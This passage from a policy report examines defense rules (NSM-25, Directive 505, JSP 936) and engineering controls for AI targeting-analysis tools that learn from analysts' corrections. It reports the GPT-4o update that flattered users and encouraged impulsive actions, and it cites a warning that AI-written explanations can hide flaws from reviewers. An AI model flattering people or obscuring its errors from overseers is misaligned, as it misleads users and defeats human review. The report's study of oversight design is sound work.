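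Under the other provision, if an AI model could reveal classified data it has been exposed to, its output normally takes the highest classification of all that data. GRAIT stores measurements of the pixels an analyst has labeled, so correcting it on one secret image might raise the classification of every map it helps to draw afterward, unless the agency decides that nobody could recover anything secret from those measurements.

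### What happened to the 2024 framework

In October 2024, President Biden issued a national security memorandum on AI, NSM-25, and a companion framework that restricted some uses of AI and set minimum practices for managing risk. Trump's memorandum rescinds NSM-25 "and associated guidance", which almost certainly includes the framework, although the memorandum does not name it. The official *Artificial Intelligence Ethics Framework for the Intelligence Community* page still listed the framework in July 2026, probably because nobody had updated the page.

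Directive 505 itself appears to remain in force, because its legal authority comes from statutes and an older executive order. ODNI's *Intelligence Community Directives*, the official list, still included it in July. But the directive requires agencies to assess the impact of their AI and manage its risks according to the framework that Trump has rescinded. An agency can still follow the directive's own rules on audits and accountability, but it is much less clear which minimum practices it must apply.

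Trump ordered a replacement governance policy within 90 days, by September 3, and agencies must then revise their own rules to match it. Until they do, Directive 505 will keep referring to a framework that no longer has any force of its own. The agencies also have ethics principles from 2020, but these are general norms that do not override laws or policies, according to MeriTalk's *ODNI Released AI Principles Framework for IC*.

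### Why the weapons directive does not settle the matter

Defense Department Directive 3000.09, often cited as the American rule on human control of military AI, covers autonomy in weapons. It requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force. A tool that labels trucks in satellite images is not a weapon, so the directive does not determine how often someone must test it or who may correct it.

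The directive may not cover a labeling mistake even when it leads to an attack. If an officer orders a strike on the mislabeled irrigation truck, people have chosen the target and authorized the force. The weapon may therefore meet every requirement of the directive even though nobody looked carefully at the image.

The directive may change. Trump ordered an update by September 3, but the department does not appear to have published one. Tan (2026) argues in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* that the directive's definitions need updating because people cannot agree on what counts as an autonomous weapon. Most analysis tools would still fall outside a clearer definition.

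### Britain's JSP 936

The Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), known as JSP 936, explicitly covers object recognition in surveillance and AI in decision-support tools. It uses "must" for compulsory requirements and "should" for good practice that staff should follow as far as possible.

Several of the compulsory rules are directly relevant to interactive machine learning. When new training data changes a model, testers must check its existing behavior as well as the new behavior. The document gives catastrophic forgetting as one reason, so this rule addresses the detector that began flagging desert rocks after it learned about the Arctic. Users must take part in testing after retraining. Teams must also keep separate data for training, testing and independent verification, and record where data came from. They must keep version control over all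 data that influences the output, which, read literally, includes every correction the model learns from.

When people and AI learn from each other's behavior, another rule requires case-by-case assurance of each team's overall behavior. If 20 analysts each train a local model, their organization might need 20 assessments, whereas a shared model might need fewer. The rule therefore makes local models more expensive, although they keep one analyst's mistakes from affecting the models other analysts use.

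Plans for online learning should include how to control it, and a subject expert should check AI output that supports important or risky decisions, but these safeguards are only recommendations. Staff must be trained until they are competent, and the training should help users calibrate their trust. Each major defense organization must appoint a Responsible AI Senior Officer, and all have done so, according to the UK Defence Journal.

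JSP 936 is less strict in practice than its "musts" suggest. Its cover note describes it as in many ways an "aiming point or ideal end state", because many supporting tools do not exist yet. Teams that cannot comply may adapt the requirements if they assess and manage the extra risk. Part 2, which contains the ethical risk assessment toolkit, is not public, according to AI Knowledge Tree's *JSP 936*. The ministry promised to review the policy at least every two years, so a review of the November 2024 version was due by November 2026.

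### Earlier and international recommendations

Much of this resembles advice from the US National Security Commission on AI, a temporary body that Congress created. In 2021 it recommended that agencies test people and machines together, keep monitoring systems after deployment, document how they built them and name the people responsible. The commission could only advise, and it closed later that year.

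The main international statement is the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the United States launched in 2023 and dozens of countries have endorsed. It is not legally binding. According to an official account posted by the 315th Airlift Wing, it covers decision support and the fusion of intelligence data as well as weapons. Under the declaration, states should train the people who use or approve military AI to understand its limits, so they can make informed judgments and reduce the risk of automation bias. The aim is sound, but there is little evidence about which training works. In the experiment with West Point cadets, knowledge of AI did not explain why they resisted bad advice better than civilians.

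The declaration also says that states should make sure, for instance through monitoring, that systems that keep learning have not lost critical safety features. That is more than the American documents contain on the subject, but far less than JSP 936 does.

| Document and status | Review and responsibility | Testing | Records | Training | Learning from corrections |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US defense principles, 2020 (principles) | Staff use judgment and stay responsible | Throughout a system's life | Auditable methods and data | Staff should understand the technology | Nothing specific |
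| US defense strategy, 2026 (binding, not a statute) | No review rule; one leader for each priority project | Officials must remove "blockers" | Figures on speed, use and impact | No rule for users | Fast updates from feedback, with no check on it |
| US defense act, 2025 (statute) | Intelligence agency heads evaluate their AI | Standards and procedures for models | Performance tracking | AI in cybersecurity training | Security policy must cover data poisoning |
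| NSPM-11, 2026 (presidential order) | Commanders and agency heads answer for lawful use | Standard methods due in October | Reporting rules to follow | Shared AI curriculum | Nothing specific |
| Directive 505, 2025 (binding on intelligence agencies) | Staff can reject findings and stay accountable | Continuous or periodic | Registry, audits, notices on AI output | Skills for each role | Feedback and change notices only |
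| JSP 936, 2024 (binding and advisory parts) | Named senior officer; expert checks advised | Old and new behavior after updates | Data origins and versions | Until staff are competent | Several rules apply |
| Political Declaration, 2023 (not binding) | Senior officials oversee high-consequence uses | Throughout a system's life | Auditable methods and data | Limits of AI and automation bias | Monitoring for lost safety features |

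### Maven and Claude in the war with Iran

The Maven Smart System combines analysis with targeting. Directive 505 does not directly govern its use by US Central Command, which ran the American campaign against Iran, because Central Command is a military command and not one of the 18 intelligence agencies. The weapons directive does not govern Maven's suggestions either, as long as people choose the targets.

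The campaign's scale is its best-documented feature. The Pentagon counted 13,000 strikes, or about 340 a day. The evidence that language models played a role comes from press reports. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) cites the *Washington Post* for the claim that Central Command used Anthropic's model Claude through Maven. According to the paper's summary of that reporting, Claude helped generate and prioritize about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours.

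In O'Connor's account of the war, by contrast, US and Israeli forces struck more than 1,000 targets in that time. If both figures were exact and covered the same targets, people would have rejected almost none of the system's suggestions. More likely, the two accounts describe roughly the same number in different words. Neither includes the number of suggestions people rejected, which would be much better evidence of human review than the number of strikes.

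The figure of 5,000 targets a day in Manson's book on Maven is the rate at which the program can produce targets. Forces in Iran struck far fewer on an average day. The published accounts also do not establish that analysts' corrections retrained any model during the war.

How the speed affected people's judgment is a matter of interpretation. Kane and Chaudhry argue that people tend to defer too much to language models because the models' recommendations are articulate and include precise coordinates. This is plausible and consistent with the reported Pentagon finding on the Minab school strike, though that was one strike with several causes.

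The department has since moved toward more automation and more suppliers. Kane and Chaudhry report that, after a dispute with Anthropic over limits on the use of Claude, it increased the number of companies approved to supply advanced AI for its most highly classified networks from one to eight. The companies agreed to "lawful operational use", according to the Washington Examiner's *Understanding the Pentagon's push to become an 'AI-first fighting force'*. In June, *Agentic-AI tool aims to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’* (Tucker, 2026) reported on a tool built from AI agents and on continuing concerns about how to govern them.

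### The dispute over speed and safeguards

Officials who want fewer procedures argue that delay is dangerous. In the strategy, Hegseth writes that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". He has said the department now treats barriers to testing, data sharing and contracting as "operational risks", according to Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*. Analysts who wait a year for approval keep using an older model, whose errors can also lead to deaths.

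An invented example shows when this argument works. Suppose an old detector finds 80 of every 100 launchers. A new one finds 90, or 30 if it has a hidden fault that only further testing would reveal. If the chance of such a fault is 10%, the new detector will find 84 on average, and it makes sense to deploy it at once. If the chance is 20%, it will find 78 on average, and the department should keep the old one until testing is finished. The break-even chance is about 17%, and a department that routinely skips the tests will have trouble finding out whether the chance of a fault is higher or lower than that.

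Two critics, Kane and Chaudhry, agree with officials that many of the barriers were long overdue for removal, but write that the department has not built the policies, staff or infrastructure to replace them. They report that it missed its own July deadline for demonstrating its priority AI projects. They also argue that skipping evaluation can slow adoption, because operators learn to distrust and work around a model whose weaknesses nobody has identified.

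Some of Kane and Chaudhry's evidence is weaker. They cite a 2025 benchmark on which advanced models made up answers to between 27% and 85% of short factual questions, but newer models may do much better. They also write that Trump's memorandum did not identify an office responsible for assurance. It gave no single office the job and directed no money to it, but it did make several officials jointly responsible for an assurance strategy and testing methods. The 30-day goal for new models, which they attribute to the memorandum, comes from the January strategy.

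Commentators disagree about the memorandum's direction. The privacy group EPIC writes in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) that it pays "lip service" to constitutional rights. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes a shift from putting governance first to putting speed first. Klare's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* (2026) describes the administration as more cautious than before. The memorandum orders both rapid adoption and "rigorous" testing, so its text supports both readings. How cautious it proves will depend largely on the policies and testing methods that officials write under it.

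The timetable supports the critics' case. The waiver board dates from January 2026, but the new testing methods were not due until October and the assessments of major systems are not due until 2028. Trump rescinded the 2024 framework immediately but allowed 90 days for its replacement. The Pentagon's responsible-AI office was still mostly unstaffed in February. But the public record does not show which requirements the board has waived, so outsiders cannot tell whether analysts have lost a test that would have caught a serious fault.

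The department's measures of success could also discourage careful review. Under the strategy, future funding for an AI system will depend mainly on how much people use it and how it affects missions. Because accepting every suggestion produces high usage figures, a tool may look less successful when analysts stop to redraw a bad outline.

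## How to build oversight of corrections into a system

Defense rules mostly state goals, such as retesting a model after it changes. *Key Considerations for the Responsible Development and Fielding of Artificial Intelligence* (Horvitz, Young et al., 2021) notes that there is often a gap between stating such goals and putting them into practice. The example of the truck loaded with irrigation pipes shows what closing that gap requires. The tool again labels the truck a missile launcher with 70% confidence, but this time the analyst notices the pipes and changes the label to "farm truck".

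### The path of one correction

The software changes the label on the analyst's map immediately because the correction is urgent there. It also queues a copy of the correction for the training data, which can be updated later.

| Step | What happens to the truck's new label | What the control rests on |
|---|---|---|
| Record | The software stores the old and new labels, the image, the model version, the analyst's name and the reason | Official guidance |
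| Separation | The map changes now, and the training copy waits | Engineering judgment |
| Second review | Another analyst checks the label if it is consequential or disputed | Experiments, with mixed results |
| Release test | Engineers train a new version and test it on held-out items | Official guidance, with test sizes from statistics |
| Approval | A named person accepts or refuses the new version | Official guidance on responsibility; engineering judgment on approving every update |
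| Gradual release | A few analysts use the new version before the rest | Engineering judgment |
| Rollback | The team restores the old version if the new one fails | Official guidance on switching systems off; engineering judgment on how |

Recording the reason for each correction gives a later reviewer something to check. A specific reason, such as "pipes visible in the 10:40 image", is easier to verify than "looks wrong". *Smart Lies and Sharp Eyes*, a review of AI in cancer diagnosis, similarly recommends recording each case in which a pathologist overrides the software. But if an analyst makes 150 corrections a day, spending 20 seconds explaining each one takes 50 minutes. A short menu of common reasons would be enough for most corrections, with a written note for the important ones.

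The record also has to include the suggestions that analysts accept. If the analyst had overlooked the pipes, the wrong label would still be headed for the training data, with no correction to inspect. A second review that covers only changed labels can find overcorrections but not undercorrections.

Separating the map from the training data means the tool will keep mislabeling similar trucks until the next release, but it lets reviewers remove a mistake before the model learns it. *FAST²* (2017), which presents a tool for finding relevant research papers, describes the problem with learning from labels immediately. Having two people review every item and a third settle disagreements catches errors right away but at least doubles the effort. Rechecking selected items later takes much less effort, but by then the model has already learned from the wrong labels. With a queue, an organization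 can recheck only selected items and still finish before training begins.

The queue should automatically send a second reviewer any label that could lead to an attack, any that adds or removes a rare target, any on which two analysts disagree, and any where an analyst has overruled a high-confidence model suggestion. It should also send a random sample of accepted suggestions.

### Measuring reviewers with known answers

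An organization can estimate how often its reviewers make mistakes by mixing items with known answers into their ordinary work. Items with a wrong suggestion are used to estimate each reviewer's undercorrection rate, and items with a right suggestion are used to estimate the overcorrection rate. The software must keep all these items out of the maps and the training data.

Suppose an analyst reviews 1,000 suggestions a week, including 10 planted wrong ones and 10 planted right ones. If the analyst accepts three of the wrong ones in the first week, the true undercorrection rate could be from about 10% to 60%. After ten weeks and 30 misses in 100, the range narrows to about 21% to 39%. Even a perfect score leaves uncertainty. *We Fixed the Scorer First* (2026), a study of AI code review, calculates that after 40 checked items with no disagreements, the true disagreement rate could still be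 as high as about 7%.

The rates also help estimate how many real errors remain. If a reviewer who misses 30% of the planted errors has corrected 140 real ones, there were probably about 200 to begin with, and the reviewer missed about 60.

That estimate assumes the planted errors are as hard to spot as the real ones. Beck and colleagues found that people catch a wrong digit far more often than a broken rule, so a test made up of obvious slips would overstate how many errors reviewers catch. The correct answers also need to come from better evidence than the reviewers have, such as a later image or a visit to the site. Planted errors make the tool look worse than it is, which could make reviewers more careful than usual. In the example the effect is small, because the share of wrong suggestions rises only from 5% to 5.9%.

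Supervisors can also look for changes over time. *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, a feasibility study in radiology, measured how often each reader agreed with an AI tool in ten sessions over three months. It calculated that 18 chest X-rays per session would be enough to detect a medium-sized change. A reader who agrees more often may have become complacent or may have learned that the tool is usually right. Supervisors could tell which by checking the reader's decisions against known answers.

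### Why a second reviewer helps less than it seems

If two reviewers each miss 30% of errors and work independently, both will miss 0.3 × 0.3, or 9%. If they always make the same mistakes, both will miss 30%, and the second review achieves nothing. The general formula is:

both miss = m² + r × m × (1 − m)

Here m is the share of errors that each reviewer misses, and r is the correlation between their misses, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical).

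*Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) measured r for software. Researchers planted errors in scientific papers and compared which errors different AI reviewers detected. The average correlation between pairs of reviewers was 0.39. At that value, two reviewers who each miss 30% of errors would both miss 17%, nearly twice the 9% obtained by multiplying their miss rates. Two analysts could be more or less alike than two programs, but some errors are hard for everybody to detect, so a correlation of zero is unlikely.

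When both reviewers see a wrong suggestion, each becomes more likely to err. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with a simulated AI. Inexperienced readers gave the correct rating 79.7% of the time when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong, compared with 82.3% and 45.5% for very experienced readers. Two inexperienced readers who saw the same wrong suggestion would therefore both be wrong about 64% of the time, and two very experienced readers about 30%, even if their mistakes were otherwise independent.

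Experience may protect people better in other tasks. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, inexperienced readers called 63% of certain aneurysm-free scans unremarkable when they worked alone, but only 23% when the AI had marked a false aneurysm. For very experienced readers, the figure was 63% in both cases. Each percentage comes from only 30 readings, so a smaller effect on experts is still possible. Both experiments support giving the second review to the more senior analyst.

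People may also try less hard when they know somebody else is checking. *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* cites two aviation studies in which pairs of people detected no more autopilot failures than individuals did. In a team experiment using a simulated chemical plant, two people together checked about as many automated decisions as one person working alone. The second reviewer should therefore see the image without the tool's suggestion or the first analyst's answer, and should also be tested on items with known answers.

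A different model could do the second review more cheaply, but *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) argues that AI code reviewers need both different training and an outside reference to check against. Likewise, two models from different companies may both mistake the truck's pipes for missiles if neither has trained on farmland, so they would still need a fresh image to check against.

### Deciding before seeing the suggestion

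The tool can hide its suggestion until the analyst has chosen a label, so that the analyst's first judgment is independent. Experiments show a clear benefit when the suggestion is wrong. In the first experiment by Agudo and colleagues, 66.2% of people who judged a defendant before seeing wrong AI advice were correct, compared with 36.8% of those who saw the advice first.

Most of that benefit disappeared once people saw the advice and could change their answer. Of those who had judged first, 43.2% were still correct, compared with 34.2% of those who saw the AI's assessment from the start, and the difference was not statistically significant. Delaying the advice also lowered initial accuracy when the advice was right. Of the people who judged first, 35.1% got both of those cases right on their own, compared with 63.2% of the people who had already seen the advice.

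Professionals may hold on to their first judgments more firmly. *Who Goes First?* (2022) had 19 veterinary radiologists examine X-rays with AI help. When the AI flagged a problem, those who saw the flag from the start reported the problem 71% of the time, compared with 65% for those who had to decide first. The second group changed only 70 of 10,560 answers after seeing the AI's findings. Overall accuracy was almost the same, at 91% and 90%, because the AI was usually right and its influence helped more often than it hurt. The study was too small to detect a slight difference.

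In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, participants who had already interpreted an X-ray lost 4.8 percentage points of accuracy after seeing wrong AI feedback and gained 13.4 after seeing correct feedback. Students lost 9.6 points after wrong feedback. An organization that asks for a judgment before showing AI feedback should therefore save that judgment, even if the person later changes it.

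*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) tested a way to keep human and AI judgments separate throughout. A person and an AI each decide alone. If they agree, their answer stands; otherwise, a second person, also working without AI advice, breaks the tie. The researchers simulated this with existing decisions from ten datasets, on subjects such as skin cancer and deepfakes. The method was right 4.45 percentage points more often than people who received AI advice, though it needed the second person in 22% to 49% of cases.

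That is good evidence for using independent judgments to raise average accuracy, but it is less encouraging for training data. When the AI was wrong, the method did about 12 points worse than people with AI advice. People who disagreed with wrong advice usually kept their own correct answer. The tiebreaker, who faced a hard case alone, rejected the AI's wrong answer only 47% of the time. Average accuracy still improved because the AI was right in 77% of cases. The remaining errors are therefore more often the AI's own, which retraining would reinforce.

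The added time varies. In *From routine full-spine radiographs to decision-oriented Risser stratification*, three surgeons grading spine X-rays took 10 to 12 seconds longer per case without AI. In *Artificial intelligence–assisted breast ultrasound*, the median reading took 6 seconds without AI and 3 with it. The veterinary radiologists averaged about 190 seconds per image whichever came first, so a few extra seconds would hardly be noticeable.

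If an analyst labels 600 objects a day and needs 10 more seconds for each one when the suggestion is hidden, hiding every suggestion would add 100 minutes. Hiding it for only 30 objects, chosen at random or because they are consequential, would add 5 minutes. This works for labels that take one click, but it makes little sense for outlines, because an analyst who draws the shoreline before seeing GRAIT's suggestion has already done the work the tool was supposed to save.

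Analysts under time pressure may need the protection most. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) measured how much pathologists' final estimates depended on the AI's advice and on their own earlier estimates. Under time pressure, the weight of the AI's advice rose from 0.41 to 0.48, and the weight of their own earlier estimates fell from 0.57 to 0.50.

### How large a release test has to be

Suppose the team tests the new version of the model on 400 held-out items and it gets 360 right. The 95% margin around that 90% is:

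1.96 × √(0.9 × 0.1 / 400) = 0.029, or about 3 percentage points

The true accuracy is therefore probably between 87% and 93%. A one-point decline would add only four wrong answers, too few to distinguish from chance. If each of ten monthly releases were one point worse than the last, accuracy could fall from 90% to 80% without any single test showing a clear decline. So the team should compare each new version with both the previous version and the one that testers originally approved.

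More items reduce the margin, but slowly, since halving it takes four times as many. Engineers can gain a lot by testing both versions on the same items and counting only those on which one is right and the other wrong. In the following example, the new version is one point worse. It breaks 2.5% of the old version's answers and fixes 1.5%:

| Test | Measured decline | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|
| 400 different items for each version | 1 point | ± 4.2 points |
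| The same 400 items for both | 1 point | ± 2.0 points |
| 4,000 different items for each version | 1 point | ± 1.3 points |
| The same 4,000 items for both | 1 point | ± 0.6 points |

Only the last test can detect the decline. If the two possible labels are "launcher" and "not a launcher", an expert has to label only the 160 test items on which the two versions disagree, because on the rest they are either both right or both wrong.

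*Continuous Integration of Machine Learning Models with ease.ml/ci* (Renggli, Karlaš and colleagues, 2019) describes a system for testing new versions of a model. Measuring accuracy to within one percentage point with 99.99% reliability takes more than 46,000 labels by a standard method. If the old and new versions differ on no more than 10% of items, about 2,200 labels are enough to measure the change in accuracy that precisely, which is about three hours' work at 5 seconds a label. The team still needs a fully labeled sample to find errors that both versions make.

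The team should release a new version only if the test shows that any decline is smaller than a limit set in advance. If the rule instead blocked only versions with a proven decline, a version could pass more easily on a small test, which is more likely to miss a real decline. With a limit of one point, a new version that tied with the old one on the same 4,000 items would pass, because the margin of error is 0.6 points. A tie on 400 items would not be enough, because the margin would be larger than the limit.

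Rare targets need a separate test set because a random one contains too few of them. If 1% of objects are launchers, a random set of 400 objects contains about four. If the old version found all four and the new version missed them all, accuracy would fall by only one point. A separate set of 100 launchers would measure a recall of 90% to within about 6 points, and a set of 400 would measure it to within about 3. The team also needs a large set of ordinary scenes to measure false alarms, and should keep test sets from earlier missions to check whether new versions perform worse on them.

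A test set becomes less reliable the more often developers reuse it. If a developer tries 20 versions that are all truly 90% accurate and whose errors are unrelated, the best one will score about 93% on 400 items by luck. *A Data Quality-Driven View of MLOps* (2021) therefore recommends using a test set only once or hiding it from the developer completely. Renggli and colleagues set a limit on how often a team can reuse one. To test 32 versions to within one percentage point with 99.99% reliability, their basic method needs about 157,000 labels if developers learn each result and 63,000 if they do not. Their system cannot detect a change in the scene, such as when a unit moves to the Arctic but its test set still shows the desert. The queue can supply newer test items if the team reserves, say, every tenth reviewed item for future tests instead of training.

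### Approval, gradual release and rollback

Somebody has to decide how to act on test results. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company behind ChatGPT relied too heavily on favorable results when it updated its GPT-4o model in April 2025. OpenAI trained the update partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI believes the ratings helped weaken another training signal that had limited this behavior.

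OpenAI's update did well on the standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behavior "felt" slightly off, but no test measured flattery, and OpenAI released the update anyway. It completed the release on a Friday, recognized the flattery problem by Sunday and began restoring the old version on Monday, a process that took about 24 hours. It has since promised to block releases over concerns like the testers' even when the numbers look good.

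This is a single case, and a thumbs-up is a much vaguer signal than an analyst's correction. But the case still shows why the person who approves a version should be free to reject it because of an expert's doubts. For the approval to do much more than assign blame, that person should see the test results, the reviewers' error rates and any objections, and their performance review should not depend on meeting the release date.

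Giving a new launcher detector to only two of 20 analysts for a week limits the damage if it is faulty. If each analyst reviews 1,000 suggestions and a fault spoils 1% of them, 20 suggestions are wrong instead of 200. But the analysts may like the new version because it raises fewer alarms, without noticing that it misses launchers. The trial should therefore include planted launchers and a search of images in which the detector raised no alarm.

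To roll back a model, the team needs the old model, its training data and a list of the maps and reports made with the new one. Restoring the old model fixes future suggestions but leaves the wrong labels in place. After data poisoning, the team would also have to remove the suspect account's labels and retrain the model.

### Learning at once or after review

Whether the model learns immediately or after review is a separate choice from whether analysts share one model or each have their own. The combinations differ in speed, in how far an error can spread and in who can answer for it:

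| Arrangement | Speed | Reach of a wrong correction | Accountability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate, local | Seconds or minutes | One analyst's later suggestions | Clear, but colleagues may never notice the error |
| Immediate, central | Seconds or minutes | Every analyst, before anyone checks it | Weak, because the model keeps changing under many hands |
| Reviewed, local | Days or weeks | One analyst, if it passes review | Clear, but every model needs its own test |
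| Reviewed, central | Days or weeks | Every analyst, if it passes review | Clear for each version, with one test and one approver |

Immediate central learning has the worst combination of reach and accountability, and it is hard to justify in work that feeds targeting. Reviewed central learning is the easiest to govern, but it loses much of these tools' appeal because an analyst who has corrected one lake wants better suggestions for the next one the same day.

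A compromise is to let a local copy of the model learn during a job and discard what it learned at the end. GRAIT, for example, could use the analyst's corrections to finish one set of images and then return to the approved version, while the corrections go through the queue to a shared model. A reset button would let the analyst return to the approved version mid-job if the suggestions got worse. The local copy would still be untested, so its output would need closer checking than the approved version's. This recommendation rests on engineering judgment, because none of the experiments above compared the four arrangements.

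### Requirements from MITRE and from police investigators

MITRE, a nonprofit organization that runs research centers for the US government, has tried to turn research on automation into requirements that engineers can use. In *Quenching the Thirst for Human-Machine Teaming Guidance*, McDermott, Walker and colleagues (2017) screened 76 papers, summarized 39 and sorted the advice into ten themes, such as calibrated trust and the ability to redirect the machine. McDermott, Dominguez and colleagues (2018) published a longer version, the *Human-Machine Teaming Systems Engineering Guide*. The guide gives advice based on research and states that it is not official government policy.

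Several of the guide's requirements apply to a tool that learns from corrections. The tool must show users where they can rely on it, where it needs more oversight and where its performance is unacceptable. It must make its changes visible as it adapts, let users override it, and let them produce solutions without it. This last requirement supports asking users for their own judgment before showing them the tool's suggestion. The tool must also show when it last updated its information, which might have helped with the outdated intelligence on the school in Minab.

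The requirements are deliberately general, and McDermott and colleagues expect engineers to adapt them after interviewing at least three to five experts in each role. For the launcher detector, engineers might make the reliability requirement specific enough to build and test: "The tool shall show its recall and false-alarm rate for the current terrain and season, and shall display a warning if it has fewer than 100 test items from either."

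Some requirements also conflict with an analyst's needs. Under the guide, designers should minimize false alarms so that people develop calibrated trust, but with a given detector, fewer false alarms usually mean more missed launchers. Most of the guide is about people who use or direct automation, so it is less useful for deciding whose corrections should train the automation.

Nowack, Alrajeh and colleagues (2025) interviewed 12 criminal investigators in one British agency about a tool under development for *Towards User-Centred Design of AI-Assisted Decision-Making in Law Enforcement*. They extracted 827 separate requirements from the interview notes.

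The investigators' preferences fit reviewed learning better than immediate learning. They wanted speed but put accuracy first. One preferred that the tool indicate when its output was uncertain. Another would be "happy to take the time" to explain why they had changed its output, which supports recording the reasons for corrections. They wanted the tool to adapt to new kinds of crime, though one said this need not happen "week by week" and wanted wider agreement on which categories the tool should use. Their suggestions for how often to check the whole system ranged from monthly to yearly.

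Defense analysts might answer differently from investigators, although both face large volumes of data and opponents who change their methods. A military unit can move to a new climate in a day, and a yearly check would be far too slow for a detector that learns from every shift. Analysts may never learn whether a label was right, whereas a court may test an investigator's evidence. During a campaign of hundreds of strikes a day, analysts may also have less time to explain themselves than investigators do.

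The interviews also recorded what people expected to do, which may not match what they do after six months with the tool. Nowack and colleagues acknowledge that their findings do not generalize to other settings. They expect retraining on investigators' feedback to reduce bias, but it will do so only if the feedback is less biased than the model, so the feedback needs checking too.

### What reviewers cannot see

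The British laboratory LASR objects that reviewers cannot catch what they cannot see, and none of these controls fully solves that problem. LASR also regards review as a temporary safeguard, because people cannot react as fast as increasingly independent systems. It warns that an explanation written by an AI may hide the flaw a reviewer is looking for.

The point about speed is weaker for training data than for a live decision, because a correction can wait until someone has time for it. The point about visibility is much harder to answer. Suppose a tool makes 100 errors, and 20 of them are invisible in the image, perhaps because the enemy has built convincing decoys. A reviewer who misses 10 of the 80 visible errors will miss 30 in all. Adding a second, fully independent reviewer cuts the visible misses to about one, but the 20 invisible errors remain. The total is therefore about 21, well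 above the 9 expected from multiplying two 30% miss rates, and a third reviewer would make almost no difference.

Known-answer items do not solve this problem, because they contain only errors that somebody has already recognized. Release tests have a similar weakness. OpenAI, for example, had no release test for flattery, but people noticed something that its tests did not measure. That failure is also a reason not to replace reviewers with tests.

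LASR proposes keeping human review, but as one part of a wider approach that includes stress tests and systems that can withstand deception. For the launcher detector, a separate team could try to fool both the tool and its analysts with decoys, new camouflage and altered images. Other evidence, such as radar, a later photograph or a report from the ground, can expose some errors that no one could see in the original image.

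If the tool becomes so accurate that reviewers spoil more labels than they fix, reviewers would still be needed, but their time would be better spent checking random samples and unfamiliar terrain and comparing labels with outside evidence. To know when that change is justified, someone would have to keep measuring the accuracy of both the tool and the reviewers.
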